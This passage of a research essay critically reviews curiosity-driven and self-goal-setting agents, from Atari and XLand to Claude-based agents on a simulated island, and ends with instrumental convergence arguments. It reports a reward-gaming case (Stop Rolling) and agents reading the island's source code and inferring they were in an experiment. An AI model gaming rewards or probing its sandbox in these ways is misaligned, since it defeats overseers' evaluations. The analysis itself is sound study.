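Burda and colleagues also look to the games for an explanation, suggesting that the match "may be because" game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at leading people through a series of challenges. In their discussion, they write that in environments designed by humans, the outside reward is "perhaps often aligned with the objective of seeking novelty". They don't hedge in the next sentence, where they give the designers' skill as the reason, or in the abstract, where they report "a high degree of alignment". No experiment in the study tests the explanation, so it is better to rely on the cautious wording. Even the unhedged sentences apply only to games that people designed.

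The 75% depends on what designers chose to reward. Suppose the researchers kept all 48 games and all the recorded play, but added a second version of each game in which every point counts as a loss. The curious agents never received the score as a reward, so their behaviour would be the same. They would beat random play in 36 of the original games and, ignoring ties, in the reversed versions of the other 12, for a total of 48 out of 96, or half.

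Leaving the bricks alone in Breakout is a perfectly good goal, even though nobody would buy a version that rewarded it and a researcher who wants useful agents can ignore it. The 75% figure describes the scores that people write for games, and extending it to goals in general would require a further argument.

### The noisy television

The same study also varied the world while keeping the algorithm fixed. In a nine-room maze where the agent started in the room furthest from the goal, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With curiosity added, the agent typically learned to reach it every time.

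The researchers then put a television in the maze and added an action that switched it to a random channel. If curiosity rewards surprise measured as −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what happened, then even an agent with a perfect model receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the outcome. With 16 equally likely channels, that is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, every time the agent changes the channel. Unlike the surprise of a new room, this surprise never wears off. In the experiment, the television drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

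Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in any of the games, although the set was large and varied. To demonstrate it, they had to build a world in which one extra object exposed it.

The television is weaker evidence against gathering information in general. A random channel contains nothing the agent can learn, so an agent that follows learning progress should soon stop watching it, just as the arms in Laversanne-Finot and colleagues' experiments largely ignored a ball that moved at random. The failure is specific to a particular measure of curiosity, but it still shows that a result about "curiosity" needs to be reported with a description of the world the agent was tested in.

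### Testing with someone else's reward

Game scores are one example of an outside reward, which the tester sets after the agent has trained on its own. The usual two-phase test resembles Sigaud and colleagues' protocol. The tester gives the agent little or no practice on this reward, then compares it with an agent that skipped the self-directed training.

Success on a test task is more informative about other goals when the designer's choice of training goals gives the arm less help. For the arm whose goals are all positions of a ball, that choice helps most if the tester rewards keeping the ball in the left half of the table but away from the edge, because this reward combines features the arm already had goals about. It helps less if the reward is for keeping a cup whole, when the camera shows the cup but no goal ever mentioned it. It helps least if the reward depends on wear in the motors,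 which the arm cannot observe.

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) turned the two-phase test into a standard benchmark, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It has three simulated bodies with four test tasks each. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk, run and flip; a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run and jump; and a robot arm has to reach four different places. Agents get up to two million steps without outside reward and then 100,000 steps with it. Each score is a share of what an agent achieves after two million steps of training on the task itself.

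Laskin and colleagues tested eight methods that shared one learning algorithm and differed only in their internal reward. Three rewarded errors or uncertainty in prediction, two rewarded variety in what the agent observed, and three rewarded skills that are easy to tell apart. All three families made some progress, but no method solved the benchmark. About a year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal performance from camera images with agents that learn a model of their world. The benchmark no longer distinguishes good methods from very good ones.

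The test rewards depend on features such as balance, speed and hand position, which the agents could observe but mostly had no goals about. But training and test are similar in other ways. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* lists as a main limitation that the world is almost identical in the two phases, which makes it easier to learn how the world works. The tasks also resemble one another: eight of the twelve require controlling the legs, and the other four require moving a hand to a particular place. None requires a robot to save energy or leave something undisturbed.

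### XLand

XLand is a simulated 3D world with a far wider range of tasks. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built it at DeepMind and trained agents in it to play games with one another, as described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). The agents aren't autotelic, since a program generates each goal and gives it to the agent. But if varied goals alone produce general habits, XLand is a good place to look for those habits.

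A goal in XLand combines conditions such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding", applied to players, floors and objects in three colours and four shapes. The designers defined about 200 such conditions, including negations. A goal might be "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere". With up to three alternatives of three conditions each, there are more than 10¹⁸ goals.

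All of those goals depend only on which of the 200 conditions are true, so none of them can distinguish states that agree on every condition. One test task, Stop Rolling, shows the effect. The player is supposed to stop a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope, but the player gets reward whenever "the sphere is not touching the bottom floor and the player is not holding it". One agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward while it fell. A later agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, which is closer to what the task's name suggests.

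The researchers tested agents on 11,746 generated tasks and on 42 tasks they wrote by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. They kept all of these out of training. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the generated tasks, and in every one that a human could do. Earning some reward can mean succeeding at only one of 900 time steps. On the hand-written tasks, the agent met its goal for an average of 585 steps out of 900, which is much harder to achieve.

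These scores are impressive, but they are for new combinations of features from training. The hand-written games use the same conditions as the training games, and part of the agent's network was trained to predict which of the relevant conditions were true. In hide and seek, the seeker's only goal is "see the opponent", which agents had trained on, though always against players who were trying to do something other than hide.

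Stooke and colleagues also describe habits that appeared across many tasks. Agents moved objects around until they recognised that they had met the goal, and they sought out other players to gather information about them, whatever their own goal was. The researchers call such behaviours "generally applicable, rather than optimal for any specific task". The information-gathering is probably the closest these experiments come to showing a convergent drive, because it persisted across enormously varied goals.

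Some of that habit came from training, however. The researchers trained five generations of agents, each learning partly by imitating the best agent of the one before. For the first two generations, they replaced the normal reward with one that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for meeting its goal, then for undoing it, then for meeting it again. Agents trained without this substitute earned reward on significantly fewer tasks. Stooke and colleagues explain that under the normal reward, an agent that changes something risks losing a reward it already has, which discourages it from touching things.

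So at the start of training, ordinary XLand goals gave agents some reason to leave the world alone, and the designers had to override it. But the last three generations trained on the normal reward and kept exploring. If exploring had been useless for those goals, further training could have removed the habit at many points.

The world and the list of conditions also made these habits useful. Finding out where other players are often helps, because they can hold the object an agent needs and many conditions mention them. The training worlds had no places where a player could get trapped, so the agents learned to explore in a way that suits a safe world. When Stooke and colleagues put a chasm in one test world, the agents fell in and stayed there. The researchers take this to suggest that the agents assumed they could not get trapped.

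Another test required an agent to lead a second player, programmed to follow it, onto a certain floor. The agent needed to experiment with the other player's behavior to discover that it would follow, and didn't. After about 30 minutes of extra training, an agent could do an easy version of the task. The agents had evidently learned to experiment with objects better than with players.

### Newer tests of self-directed exploration

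A recent experiment tests self-set goals but also changes the feature map. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) trained agents in a simplified grid version of XLand. One part of the program looks for states that are hard to reach, and a sampler picks goals of medium difficulty from them. The agent is never told the goal. It gets several episodes to discover what earns reward and repeat it, so it has to learn how to search.

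Within 20 episodes, these agents reached more than twice as many unfamiliar test goals as agents that moved at random or had trained with DIAYN, a method for learning skills that are easy to tell apart. But in two of the three sets of worlds, these agents still earned no reward on 60% of the tasks.

Pappalardo says that the feature map "encodes an inductive bias into which behaviors are worth mastering", and compares a map that counts the objects of each kind on the grid with one that records the exact grid layout and the agent's position. The table shows average rewards on some older tasks with unfamiliar room layouts, over four training runs.

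| Test task | Random agent | Goals about object counts | Goals about the exact grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross an empty 8 × 8 room | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Cross an empty 16 × 16 room | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Agents could usually unlock a door on one map but almost never did on another. The apparent advantage of exact-grid goals in the larger empty room is much less certain, because results there varied widely between runs.

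The empty rooms are also a useful test of transfer, because crossing a room depends on the agent's position, which is not part of any goal about object counts. The agents trained on those goals could observe their position, and they still did better than random agents. This is fairly good evidence that practice on one set of features can help with a reward on another.

The door results support the opposite conclusion. Exact-grid goals contain all the information in the counts, since anyone who knows the exact grid can count the objects on it, yet they failed to prepare the agent for doors. A likely reason is that an agent can meet many exact-grid goals just by walking to a new square, much as Gomes and colleagues' swarms found new speeds and distances without learning to survive. The share of practice a feature gets matters, as well as whether the goal space includes it.

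When Pappalardo continued training both kinds of agent on a large set of tasks with outside rewards, the effect of the choice of map became negligible after five billion steps. A hidden prior that strongly affects what an agent does first can therefore have little effect on what it eventually learns, provided that someone supplies the other goals.

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) tests whether agents can discover a method by experimenting. A simulated robot has to build 51 structures out of blocks and can practise without a time limit. In a later revision of the paper, GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and learning algorithms trained from scratch all failed on every non-trivial structure. Each language model had only one run per setting because of the cost, and newer models may do better.

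The tester specifies each structure by listing block positions, but building it often depends on something not in the list. One target is a T, with two blocks side by side on top of a single block. If each block is 1 unit wide, the centres of the upper two are 0.5 units either side of the middle, directly above the edges of the lower block, so they tip off. If the robot turns the lower block by 45 degrees, its corners reach about 0.71 units from the middle and the upper blocks stay up. The target does not specify rotation, so the robot has to discover that it matters.

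The T shows that a narrow reward can still make wide exploration useful, because a robot with goals only about position has a reason to learn about rotation, balance and friction. This supports the idea that information is useful for many goals, at least in a world of blocks, where position depends on so much else. But because of the agents' failures, *BuilderBench* does not yet show any agent acquiring the habit of exploring widely.

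Researchers have also begun to test exploration of computer software. *RSIAgent* (2026) presents a system whose exploration is described as autonomous, but the part that decides what to practise uses the test task as a reference. The system is then tested in interactive software, including on 82 tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. This is a sensible way to prepare for a known task, but good results would not show that the same exploration prepares an agent for tasks it has not seen. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for exploring software interfaces, calls for measures of progress that do not rely on privileged information about an interface's structure. A score based on such information reflects the tester's view of what there is to find.

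Two papers on agents built from language models report that these agents do not explore much by default. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that training on task rewards alone was not enough to produce exploration. Rewarding exploration as well made the agents better at both exploring and completing tasks. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly attributes the lack of exploration to weak incentives, since developers usually train agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible. Pursuing these tasks did not instil exploration even though it was useful for them, so evidence that a habit is useful does not show that an agent will acquire it.

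### Rewards on things the agent never observed

These tests cover new combinations of old features very well. They cover features that the agent observed but never had as goals less well. None clearly tests a reward that depends on something the agent could not observe during training. XLand agents don't see their reward or the other players' goals, but their reward depends on objects and players that they can see. Pappalardo's agents see only a 5 × 5 patch of a 13 × 13 grid at a time, but they can move to see the rest.

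Suppose a tester rewards the ball-pushing arm for keeping motor wear low. The arm has never sensed wear, so its earlier training taught it nothing about wear. If wear depends on how the arm moves, the arm can use the new reward to learn which movements cause more wear, but its habit of pushing the ball everywhere will probably put it behind an arm that starts from scratch and moves less. If the reward depends on something the arm can't affect, such as the weather, every policy does equally well, so earlier exploration gives no advantage there either.

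A less extreme and more informative experiment would be to train XLand agents on goals that never mention holding an object, then test them on goals that do. Stooke and colleagues kept particular games and worlds out of training, but their hand-written test games still used conditions the agents had seen in training. Leaving out a whole condition would show how far the agents' learned behavior extends beyond the designers' list. Repeating the experiment for each condition would show whether the result depends on which one is missing.

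### Tests built around tasks people care about

People who build these agents can reasonably reply that training and tests should have a lot in common, because the goal is to prepare agents for useful tasks. Burda and colleagues describe their wider goal as better performance on "a task of interest", and Pappalardo wants training that serves "a broad range of human-relevant tasks". *SENSEI* (2025) has the same aim and uses a vision-language model's judgments of what is interesting to steer exploration before any task is set. In a dungeon game, its agent completed two test tasks more often than an agent that sought only information.

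For this purpose, shared structure is not a flaw. A kitchen robot should practise in kitchens, and its owner won't care how well it could learn to keep every drawer shut forever. Much of the structure also comes from the world rather than the test. Objects fall and doors block the way whatever the goal is, which is why Jin and colleagues could prove that one round of exploration is enough for any reward in a world with a fixed list of states.

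The shared structure becomes a flaw when someone uses the same results to support a claim about almost any goal. Besides leaving out strange goals by accident, designers of these tests deliberately remove goals that are too easy, because an agent learns little from them. XLand accepts a training task only if a player acting at random does badly on it and the agent has not already mastered it. Pappalardo's sampler normally rejects goals that the agent already meets more than 90% of the time.

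Both rules are good for teaching, but they tend to remove the goals that give an agent the least reason to explore. "Keep the cup whole" is already met before the arm moves. If the arm breaks the cup in fewer than one attempt in ten, a rule like Pappalardo's would drop that goal from practice and keep "put the ball in the far corner". A researcher who counted only the remaining goals would find that a larger share of them reward exploration than of all the goals possible in the arm's world.

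## Agents whose goals come from language models

A designer who lists goals one at a time will always leave some out. Language seemed to avoid this problem, because a few words combine into many goals. Three verbs, five colours and twenty nouns make 300 goals of the form "grow the red plant", and each extra noun adds 15 more. A phrase can also describe something that happens over time, such as "jump twice", or something the agent has never experienced.

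A goal stated in words still needs a goal-achievement function to determine whether the words are true of the world. Whoever supplies the words also influences which goals the agent can form.

### From a scripted partner to a language model

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, an early agent of this kind. It acted in a simulated playroom with animals, plants and furniture. After an attempt, a simulated partner described in short sentences what the agent had done. The agent learned to recognise when these sentences were true and adopted them as goals. It then made up new goals by swapping words in them.

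1. Find two known sentences that differ by one word, such as "grasp red dog" and "grasp red tree".
2. Treat "dog" and "tree" as interchangeable.
3. Swap them in another known sentence, so that "grow red dog" becomes "grow red tree".

The agent could invent goals by rearranging words its partner had used, so it could practise growing a tree even if its partner had never mentioned doing that. Inventing goals made it explore more. But it could use only the partner's words, and the researchers had written the program that decided what the partner commented on.

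*A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a partner's comments matter to an agent playing ScienceWorld, a text-based game that involves tasks like heating and freezing substances. It compared a partner that commented on everything the agent achieved with one that commented only on selected achievements, and found that selectivity was important for learning. The agent set its own goals in both cases, but the partner's choice of what to comment on still shaped those goals, much as a hand-chosen goal space does.

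Researchers then replaced the scripted partner with a large language model. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues had a model describe what the agent had achieved, propose new goals and judge success. This removed the hand-written goals and rewards, but the researchers still wrote the prompts and chose the world, a text-based cooking game. In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues had a language model propose tasks in the game Minecraft. They prompted it with the ultimate goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, so the agent's exploration was partly instructed.

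A language model can also write goals as program code. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Zhang and colleagues had a model write simulated worlds together with the code that checks whether a task is complete. Code can express any condition that the simulator records, far more than a list of positions can. A model also judged whether each new task was interesting compared with earlier ones. That judgement comes from human text, as the researchers intended.

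The stronger systems of 2025 focused more on choosing among goals. *MAGELLAN* trains a language-model agent to predict its chance of achieving a goal from the goal's wording. The change in this prediction over time estimates learning progress, and practice on one goal also updates the estimates for goals with related wording. Using these estimates to choose goals, the agent mastered a large goal space that changed during training. People still set the goal template, the items that could fill it and the rule for success.

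In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a single model invent programming problems and solve them, without any example problems from people. The model earns more reward for inventing a problem the less often it solves it, but nothing if it never does. The researchers chose the three kinds of problem it could invent: predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a known output, and writing a program from examples. They also used a Python interpreter to check the solutions. The model can't set itself a goal like "Write a program that a beginner would enjoy reading", because running the program doesn't show whether anyone would enjoy reading it.

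### Thirty hours on an island

A team at MIT led by Nathan Cloos tried to remove the task generator, the reward and the judge as well. In *Is this machine playing?*, they gave Claude Code, a commercial programming assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model, control of a body on a simulated island. They call the combination Eko. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest of which is the Spire. Eko receives a text description of every object and has six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

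A program opens each session with the word "Begin" and asks the assistant to continue whenever it stops. The session and the island reset every hour, but Eko's files remain. One file records what happened, and another holds knowledge and techniques. The researchers ran thirteen of these agents for 30 hours each, all from the same starting state.

Eko is an autotelic agent only in a loose sense. It sets goals and decides whether it has met them, but it has no numerical reward. The model's weights never change, so Eko can keep what it learns from one hour to the next only in its files.

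The agents stacked cubes, climbed platforms, laid out pictures on the ground and invented simple sports. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, and four built a tower at least ten blocks high. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and rolled the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins. Agent 12 drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Some agents also rested, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

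One agent, Eko (Agent 10), corrected its own goal-achievement function. It had written a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. Eko noticed that a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The program had been grabbing each block again before it could leave the agent's reach, and had counted this as a catch. Eko cancelled the record, added a delay and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. In most of the systems described so far, an engineer wrote the rule for success and the agent could not question it.

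The researchers measured the variety of activities with a fixed list they wrote after watching recordings, and Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the activities. They acknowledge that the list limits how much diversity the measure can detect. Thirteen agents that all drew pictures on the ground would look alike on this measure even if every picture were different, while a tower and a staircase count as two activities. But the differences between runs are clear without the list. Agent 12 spent most of its 30 hours drawing and never stepped onto a raised platform, while others climbed repeatedly.

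An agent can also narrow its own goals, as agent 12 did. Early on, it recorded in its knowledge file as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it later added advice not to waste time trying. The other twelve agents all recorded a way of combining a jump with a move to get onto platforms. Agent 12's false entry had much the same effect as a designer ruling out climbing would have had.

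### Four goals set by the researchers

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals, with one hour and a fresh island for each goal. They compared the results with those of thirteen agents that had the same model and instructions but no experience of the island.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
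| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores, all above 4 blocks |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |

The experienced agents did clearly better on three of the four goals. To find out why, the researchers deleted particular pieces of knowledge from three agents' files and ran each edited agent five times on every goal, alongside an unedited copy.

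Agent 2 knew that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so it needs this technique to build more. When the researchers erased every mention of it, agent 2's average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. Agent 7 wrongly believed that it had to build towers by throwing blocks instead of placing them, and deleting this belief significantly improved its score for the tallest tower. Agent 1 knew that a throw in mid-jump goes higher. Without that knowledge, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower per object but more reliable.

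These edits are strong evidence that the written notes caused the differences, because everything else about each agent stayed the same. They cover three agents that the researchers selected, so they don't show how often notes help or hurt across all thirteen.

The comparison with inexperienced agents shows that 30 hours on the island was useful. It can't show that the benefit came from agents choosing their own goals, because the inexperienced agents had no practice at all. A third group that spent 30 hours on assigned or randomly drawn tasks would separate the effect of choosing goals from the effect of practice. One inexperienced agent even discovered the rock's effect during its test hour. After building two towers, it concluded that twelve cubes allowed no more, looked for other things to try, noticed an extra cube near the rock and went on to build five towers.

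The test goals also closely resemble what the agents had been doing. All four involve stacking, the Spire or both. The researchers had built the rock's effect into the island to see whether agents would find it, so an agent that explores is likely to come across something they put there, and one of the tests rewards finding it. None of the goals requires an agent to leave the cubes where they are or to finish with as little movement as possible.

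### How much the instructions contributed

The abstract of *Is this machine playing?* describes the agents as having "only a minimal instruction mentioning no specific task, reward, or activity". This is accurate about tasks, but the researchers also gave the thirteen agents a file called SOUL.md that described their character. The file includes the sentences "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." and says that Eko loves exploring and learning new things. The system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives in every session) tells Eko to adopt this persona. These instructions partly explain any exploring that such an agent does.

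The researchers anticipated this objection and ran five more Claude agents without the file. They also cut their own additions to the system prompt to little more than the location of the agent's folder and a command for reading the island's interface. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is the study's best evidence that the behaviour did not depend on describing Eko as curious, and it makes the abstract's wording easier to defend.

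Other instructions stayed in place, though. The agents still had the two memory files, and the researchers had written a page of guidance at the top of the knowledge file. In it, they asked the agent to label entries as verified or as hypotheses, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that follows this guidance has a reason to run experiments even if nobody calls it curious. The researchers also kept the message in which they asked agents to continue doing whatever they wanted, and the hourly resets, which they had introduced because agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The study's conclusion that Eko "did not simply wait" applies to a model with this support.

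The ablation also measured only which activities appeared in an agent's notes at any time in 30 hours, so an agent that built one tower would count the same as an agent that built fifty. Removing the file could therefore have changed how much the agents explored without changing the list of activities.

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, reports a quantitative comparison. Its researchers placed 20 language-model agents on a grid where food was scarce. Each agent began with 50 units of energy, lost one unit per step and lived for at most 100 steps. Agents could move, exchange energy, send messages, have offspring and leave text notes, which the researchers call artifacts, for others to read. The researchers ran each condition five times, for up to 3,000 steps or until the population died out.

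Three of the conditions differed only in the last lines of the system prompt. The standard version told agents that they had "no set goal" and could choose their own. It then suggested exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing, fighting or uncovering the world's hidden mechanics. The second omitted these lines and gave only the rules of the world. The third described the agent as driven by a desire to create and innovate, and encouraged it to take risks.

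| Closing lines of the prompt | Average survival of the population | Average artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice, with suggestions | 1,671.4 steps | 5.31 |
| None | 1,589.8 steps | 2.33 |
| Create and innovate | 107.8 steps | 9.62 |

The creative populations barely outlasted a single lifetime. Their agents wrote and revised notes but largely neglected food and reproduction. A few sentences of instruction therefore determined whether a population lasted for many generations or died out almost at once.

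The researchers call the standard version "minimal", but agents that received it wrote more than twice as many artifacts as agents with no closing lines. The 5% difference in survival time between the two groups means little with five runs per condition. Agents without the lines still had some direction, because the system prompt introduced each one as an autonomous living being and gave it a list of personality traits, one of which ranged from routine-oriented to curious and novelty-seeking.

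A separate language model labelled the agents' behaviour from the logs and still found communication, exploration and planning under every prompt. So *TerraLingua* and the Eko study agree that exploration can continue when the prompt no longer explicitly invites it. The two studies are harder to compare on how much the prompt matters, because their agents differed in capability and memory. The agents in *TerraLingua* used a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from a larger one, and they made each decision with little record of the past. Eko used Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, and could consult 30 hours of notes.

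### Goals from human text

A language model's training influences the goals it proposes, even when the prompt is empty. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, tools to read, write and list files, and instructed it to propose its own task when a user did not supply one. It kept notes in a file that persisted between runs. They concede that such an agent's goals are "always constrained by its implementation or system prompt", even when the prompt is as vague as a request for long-term creative impact. They therefore aimed for an agent whose behaviour looks unbounded from the outside, although its design is bounded.

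Their system prompt encouraged curiosity, and they call this "programmed curiosity". The agent did not explore its folder at all without that encouragement, but when encouraged, it often got stuck rereading the same files.

Over many unsupervised runs, the agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this list to the training data, where such exercises are common. The agent's goals were concentrated on a small part of what it could do, even though no designer had restricted it to beginners' exercises.

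Memory also changed the distribution of tasks the agent proposed. When it did not record a completed task, it often proposed the same one in the next run. It produced the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

The study is qualitative, and a model of this size from 2025 is a poor guide to what later models can do. Opus 4.7 chose far more varied projects on the island, but their content also suggests that they came from human text. Nothing about twelve cubes suggests Orion, a Christmas tree, a sundial or bowling. An agent without human language, such as the ball-pushing arm, might arrange cubes in countless ways and would have no reason to prefer the few that people recognise as pictures.

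The MIT researchers argue that memorised examples can't fully explain Eko's behaviour, because the island was new and what the agents learned there helped them later. This argument is persuasive about skills, because a model can't have memorised the route up a Spire that did not exist during its training. It is less persuasive about goals, because an agent can take the idea of bowling from human text and still have to learn how a particular rock rolls.

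Runs with other models give the clearest sign that the model matters. The researchers repeated the experiment with five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the full prompt and the file that describes Eko as curious. Both groups did a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded laying a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten agents recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files.

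A second measure, which did not depend on the list of activities, gave a similar ranking. A language model searched the logs for episodes of play, such as inventing an unnecessary rule or pretending that one object was another. It found 495 episodes in the thirteen Claude runs (about 38 per run), 112 in the five Kimi runs (about 22 per run) and 75 in the five GPT-5.5 runs (15 per run).

Different models behaved very differently when given the same written description of a curious character, and removing the description from Claude made no clear difference. These results suggest that the model affected behaviour more than the description did. They don't isolate the effect of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text, because companies train models further after that stage. Each model also ran inside its own company's programming assistant,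 with that assistant's default instructions.

Later training probably affects goals too. In *TerraLingua*, acts such as sharing energy appeared in every condition, while deception, killing and claims to territory were rare. The researchers attribute this to training that makes commercial models cooperative, and they had added traits such as dominance to offset it. Someone unaware of this training might have concluded that agents free to choose their own goals tend to become generous.

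### What the island allowed

The third source of the prior is the world. The flat-faced cubes are easy to stack, and the agent can climb the platforms. The island also resets every hour, so a lost ring or a collapsed tower sets the agent back by at most an hour. In *TerraLingua*, by contrast, agents on the grid could starve if they spent too long on side projects, and the creative populations did die out.

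The names of the objects on Eko's island are both part of the world and human text. In the text that Eko receives, the high places are called "Spire", "Peak" and "Summit", and one of the lower platforms is called "SteppingStone". These names suggest to a language model that the platforms are for climbing, and even where to start, but they would mean nothing to a program that handles only coordinates. Replacing them with neutral labels, without changing any shapes or positions, would test how much of the climbing came from the names. A designer could then restore the names and flatten the island to see whether agents look for another way to make a summit.

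In early runs without strict isolation, agents read the source code that defined the island, or found other runs and interacted with them. Some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. To prevent this, the researchers confined each agent to its own files and its own island. The limits of the final goal space were therefore partly a response to what agents had tried, which went well beyond stacking and climbing.

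The strongest evidence against a simple version of the hidden-prior objection is a technique that the designers did not know about. While jumping, agent 1 threw a block straight up, and it rose to 32.24, about six units higher than the agent had predicted. A throw from standing had reached 19.55. Eko suggested that the block had inherited some of the body's upward speed. If so, a block thrown while falling should peak lower than one thrown from standing, even though the body is still off the ground. It tried this, and the block peaked at 16.27.

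The explanation was right. The island's code sets the velocity of a thrown object to

v = s·d + 6u + 0.35b,

where s is the requested speed (up to 10), d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up and b is the velocity of the body. The last term was not in the researchers' description of the island. OpenAI's programming assistant Codex had added it when it wrote the code, and the researchers learned of its effect through the agents. Six of the thirteen Opus agents discovered it and tested it properly. None of the agents running the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models did, although those had only ten hours, and just three of the six Opus discoveries came that early.

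So an agent can find things that its designers neither intended nor knew about, which refutes the claim that such experiments can only return what researchers deliberately put in. It is weaker evidence against the broader point about priors, because the technique still depended on the commands, physics and height measurements that the island provided. Without height in its observations, Eko could not have made the comparison. Physics textbooks also explain that a thrown object keeps the thrower's motion, which probably made the right hypothesis easier to reach.

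The discovery also makes the prior harder to state. Even if the researchers had published their complete prompts and description of the island, readers would not have known that a mid-jump throw could reach the Spire. Readers would have needed the code to learn which goals were achievable, and many runs with the same model to learn which of those goals an agent was likely to choose.

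## From exploring agents to claims about convergent drives

The claim that agents with very different goals end up with the same drives predates nearly all the experiments described so far, and its best-known versions rest on argument instead of results from trained agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that certain drives will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His list includes self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources.

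Later critics test the version of the claim that Bostrom (2012) gave in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also states it more strongly, for "almost any final goal".

Under cognitive enhancement, Bostrom writes that "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information", though exploring is not a separate item on his list. He measures the value of information as the expected result of the best decision made with it minus that of the best decision made without it. Suppose a ball is in one of two closed boxes, a robot arm may open only one, and finding the ball is worth 1. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average and knowing the right box is worth 1, so the information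 is worth 0.5. By this measure information never has negative value, because the agent can ignore it.

The formula leaves out any penalty for looking. If that penalty is 0.6, the arm does better to guess. If the arm's goal is to leave both boxes shut, knowing where the ball is doesn't help. Bostrom writes that an agent may prefer less knowledge when learning takes time and effort, when it can rely on expert advice, or when its goal involves staying ignorant. His example from biology is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

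So the original thesis predicts that agents will explore where information is worth more than what they give up to get it, not that every agent will explore. How common such cases are depends on the goals and the worlds, and the designer of an autotelic agent usually chooses both.

### The version about trained networks

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) come closer to arguing from agents trained on many goals. They imagine a large network that first learns to predict data and then trains by reinforcement learning on a wide range of computer tasks. They expect it to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward. Since "many real-world tasks require the acquisition of resources", they argue, training could keep reinforcing resource acquisition as a goal. In a note, they connect this to Bostrom's thesis and say that goals that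 earn reward on many training tasks will probably be "instrumentally useful during deployment for roughly the same reasons".

They offer their claim about resources as a hypothesis and class it as a possible spurious correlation, meaning that the network would learn something that merely accompanied reward in training. They describe a small experiment by Langosco and colleagues that produced such an effect. An agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box needed one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. When testing reversed the ratio, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. Someone who saw only the test might have mistaken this for a general drive to hoard, when it came from the ratio of keys to boxes in training.

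None of these works bases its claim on autotelic agents, but a reader of the experiments might go from "this agent set its own goals and explored" to "almost any goal leads to exploring". Stooke and colleagues perhaps come nearest to this inference when they call the habits of their XLand agents generally applicable, but a program gave those agents their goals.

### Exploring for a bonus and exploring because it helps

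The inference also needs the right kind of exploring. Many agents train on a reward of the form

r = r_goal + β · b,

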